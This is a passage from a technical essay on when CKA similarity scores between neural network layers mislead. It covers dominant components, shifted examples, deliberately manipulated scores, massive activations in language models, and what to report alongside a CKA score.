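Nguyen and colleagues changed the training by adding a penalty whenever the first component explained more than 20 per cent of a layer's variance. The block disappeared, and networks trained from different seeds became more similar. Accuracy did not fall. It was 94.5 per cent with the penalty and 94.4 without it in 164-layer networks on CIFAR-10, and 75.2 with it and 74.0 without it in 224-layer networks on CIFAR-100. So the networks could classify as well without the component that had made them look so different. However, the penalty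 may also have changed the rest of the representation, so the experiment cannot show that ordinarily trained networks already agree apart from that component. A more direct test would be to take two ordinary networks, leave out the dominant images of both, and recompute the score between them.

### How far a shifted group can lower CKA

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derived the size of such effects. They start with a centred layer X and make a copy of it. In the copy, a fraction ρ of the examples stay where they are, and all the others move a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

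ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² × √d

Here m is the mean activation vector of the examples that stay, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the activation vectors, and d is the participation ratio of X.

- The factor ρ/(1 − ρ) depends on the size of the group that stays. It is 1 if half the examples stay and close to 0 if very few do.
- The ratio ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² is large if the group was already far from the centre of the cloud. For a random half of the examples it is almost 0.
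- The factor √d raises the limit for layers that spread their variance over many directions.

When c is very large, almost all the copy's variance lies along one component, which has one value for the examples that stayed and another for those that moved. CKA therefore measures only how strongly X already separated the two groups. The first two factors in the formula, multiplied together, are the share of X's variance that lies between the groups. Neither the direction of the move nor any other similarity between the layers appears in the formula.

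A single outlier is the extreme case. Let n = 10,000 and d = 25, and let the one example that is separated from the others have a typical length in X, so that the second factor is 1. The limit is then

(1/9,999) × 1 × 5 ≈ 0.0005

The two layers match perfectly on the other 9,999 examples. But the outlier has to be extreme to lower CKA much. If it moves in a direction that the layer does not otherwise use, CKA is still 0.999 when it has moved ten times the typical length of an activation vector. CKA falls to 0.71 at 45 times that length and 0.20 at 100 times.

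The move can leave the next layer unchanged. A neuron with weights w receives x · w from an unmoved example and (x + cv) · w from a moved one, where v is the direction of the move. If w is at right angles to v, the extra term c(v · w) is zero for every c. Such directions are common in late layers. For example, a layer of 64 neurons that feeds ten outputs has at least 54 independent directions in which a move changes none of the outputs.

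Davari and colleagues took a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted a linear classifier to its last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 training images. They then moved the activations for one class in a direction that did not cross the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered activations fell quickly to about 0, although the classifier still labelled more than 90 per cent of the images correctly with either set. Moving the activations for a single image also lowered CKA, but only over much larger distances.

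Using RBF CKA did little to prevent the score from falling when a large group of points moved. In a test with two clusters of 10,000 random points each, moving one cluster lowered linear CKA below 0.2. RBF CKA also fell below 0.2 when its bandwidth was the median distance or half of it. At a fifth of the median, RBF CKA did not change, but a bandwidth that small captures only very local relationships.

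Whether these low scores are mistakes depends on the purpose of the comparison. The distances between classes did change, which matters to a researcher interested in geometry. The score is misleading only as evidence about what the next layer can do with the activations.

### High scores for features of unequal value

The same researchers also found high CKA scores where they expected low ones. They compared three versions of a nine-layer network: one trained on CIFAR-10 with the true labels, one trained to memorise random labels, and one left untrained. In the first two layers, CKA between the versions was fairly high, whether or not they shared a random seed. Yet the filters looked very different, and linear classifiers trained on the layers' activations differed in how accurately they classified the images.

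Differences in the filters' appearance are weak evidence that the layers represent images differently, because filters that look nothing alike can still place the images at the same distances from one another. The linear classifiers are better evidence because they can use low-variance directions that hardly affect CKA. Two layers may therefore have high CKA but differ in how much information a linear classifier can extract. High similarity between the early layers of two networks trained from different seeds does not prove that both learned equally good features.

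### Training a network to produce a chosen score

Davari and colleagues then asked whether they could set CKA to any value they liked. They took a trained network and continued training it with the loss

(difference from the original outputs) + λ Σ ln cosh(Mᵢⱼ − Tᵢⱼ)

where Mᵢⱼ is the CKA between layers i and j, Tᵢⱼ is the target for that pair, and the sum covers all pairs of layers. They lowered λ whenever accuracy dropped too far and raised it otherwise.

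| Target for linear CKA | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| High between the first and last layers | 85.4% |
| High between all layers | 85.5% |
| Low between all layers | 85.4% |

They made the table of scores resemble a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, while the networks' accuracy stayed between 85.3 and 85.7 per cent. For the networks in the table, average accuracy on corrupted images stayed within about half a percentage point of the original 66.0 per cent. In wider networks, they replaced the pattern of scores typical of a wide network with that of a narrow one, again with little loss of accuracy.

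In a small vision transformer, however, pushing all the scores down lowered accuracy from 88.7 to 85.2 per cent. The experiment also set targets only for scores between layers of the same network, so it did not directly manipulate a score between networks trained from different seeds.

Training the network for high similarity between all layers moved part of one class far away from everything else in the last hidden layer. The training target did not specify this shift, but it is the kind that the theorem describes.

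Defenders of CKA can reply that these cases are artificial. Davari and colleagues partly agree. They write that many applications may never encounter some of these transformations, and that they do not mean to discredit CKA. Their warning applies most to models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, and much less to networks that the same researchers trained from two seeds with the same code.

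But the reply does not apply to every case of dominant directions or examples, because the networks with block structure were trained normally and had good accuracy. A few images with a plain background were enough to make two of these networks, trained from different seeds, look unrelated.

### Very large activations in language models

Language models also develop dominant examples during ordinary training, which usually raise CKA. The examples are tokens, and the dominant one is often the first token of the text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that the length of the first token's activation vector jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first few layers. In two Pythia models, with 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters, the jump appears early in training and persists. The paper also proves that when the first token's vector is this much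 longer than the others, one singular value must dominate the layer.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the start of these massive activations to one layer, where the first token's representation grows abruptly and becomes nearly the same regardless of the text.

Suppose two models are compared on 10,000 tokens from 20 texts, and in one model the first token of every text has the same activation vector, 1,000 times longer than is typical. Those 20 tokens account for more than 99.9 per cent of the variance. If the first tokens dominate the other model's activations in the same way, both layers have almost the same dominant component and CKA is close to 1, however the models represent the remaining 9,980 tokens. In the image networks, the dominant backgrounds differed between seeds, so the score fell sharply. Here the first token is the same for every model, so the same weighting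 can make unrelated representations look almost identical.

Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) found scores of this kind in *LastOPD*, where they trained a small language model to imitate a larger one. Before that training, CKA between middle layers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B was 0.99. The smaller model solved 24.5 per cent of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions, and the larger solved 82.9 per cent. In all five models they examined, the largest neuron in the residual stream had an average activation 32 to 83 times that of the median neuron.

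With all neurons included, the middle layers all had similar CKA scores with one another, averaging 0.98, so it was hard to tell from the scores which layers corresponded. CKA was then recomputed without the top 1 per cent of neurons, 20 of 2,048 in the smaller model and 25 of 2,560 in the larger one. The best matches moved closer to layers at the same relative depth, though some of the larger model's layers were not the best match for any layer. The last layers scored only 0.38.

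The large activations are more than noise, however, because the small model's final accuracy fell from 11.3 to 5.6 per cent when Yang and colleagues also left them out of the training signal. The CKA score of 0.99 compares two different models rather than two seeds of one design, so it shows that large activations can inflate CKA, but not by how much they inflate it between seeds. The risk is clear for Pythia seeds, since Pythia models develop the same dominant first token.

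### What to report with a CKA score

A CKA score is much easier to interpret alongside each layer's spectrum, which is the share of variance that each principal component explains. If the first component explains 90 per cent of the variance in each layer, the score mostly compares those two directions. The participation ratio summarises a spectrum in one number, but it can be similar for a layer with one dominant direction and a long tail and a layer with a handful of equal directions.

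The spectrum also helps with the opposite problem, in which many unimportant directions lower the score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* derives an upper limit on the score when one of two otherwise identical layers also contains strong random noise in many directions. The limit is about √(k/n), where k is the number of dimensions in the clean layer and n is the number of examples. With 25 dimensions and 10,000 examples, that is 0.05. The score can therefore be low even when the noisy layer contains a perfect copy of the signal. An unusually flat spectrum in one layer would suggest that noise is lowering the score.

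Researchers can then recompute the score after removing the first component from both layers, then the first two, and so on. If the score falls from 0.95 to 0.3 after one step, it depends on a single shared direction. If it rises from 0.05 to 0.8, a single direction that differed between the layers was obscuring their agreement elsewhere. Researchers should report the scores both with and without the removed components, because the strong directions may be what the networks learned. In the average-pooling layer of Kornblith and colleagues' networks, removing the top ten components would remove nearly everything shared by networks trained from different seeds.

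Dominant examples need the same treatment. They may differ between two seeds, so researchers have to find them in each network separately and leave out both sets. With language models, they can leave out the first token of every text. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) avoids that token by using only the last token of each prompt.

A second measure helps if it weights the directions differently. In the outlier example, where one of 10,000 points moves by 100 times the typical length, linear CKA falls to 0.20, but Procrustes similarity falls only to about 0.71. Neighbour overlap stays close to 1 because the other points keep almost all their neighbours. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and stating which kind of similarity each captures. They single out Procrustes distance as easy to interpret.

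*Convergence Without Understanding* follows much of this advice in a comparison of 14 language models. It reports neighbour overlap and SVCCA alongside linear CKA, with confidence intervals for averages over the 91 pairs of models and permutation tests for the main comparisons. The intervals show how much an average could vary, but they can be narrow even when the same dominant direction sets the score in every pair. Detecting this requires the spectrum or a score computed without that direction.
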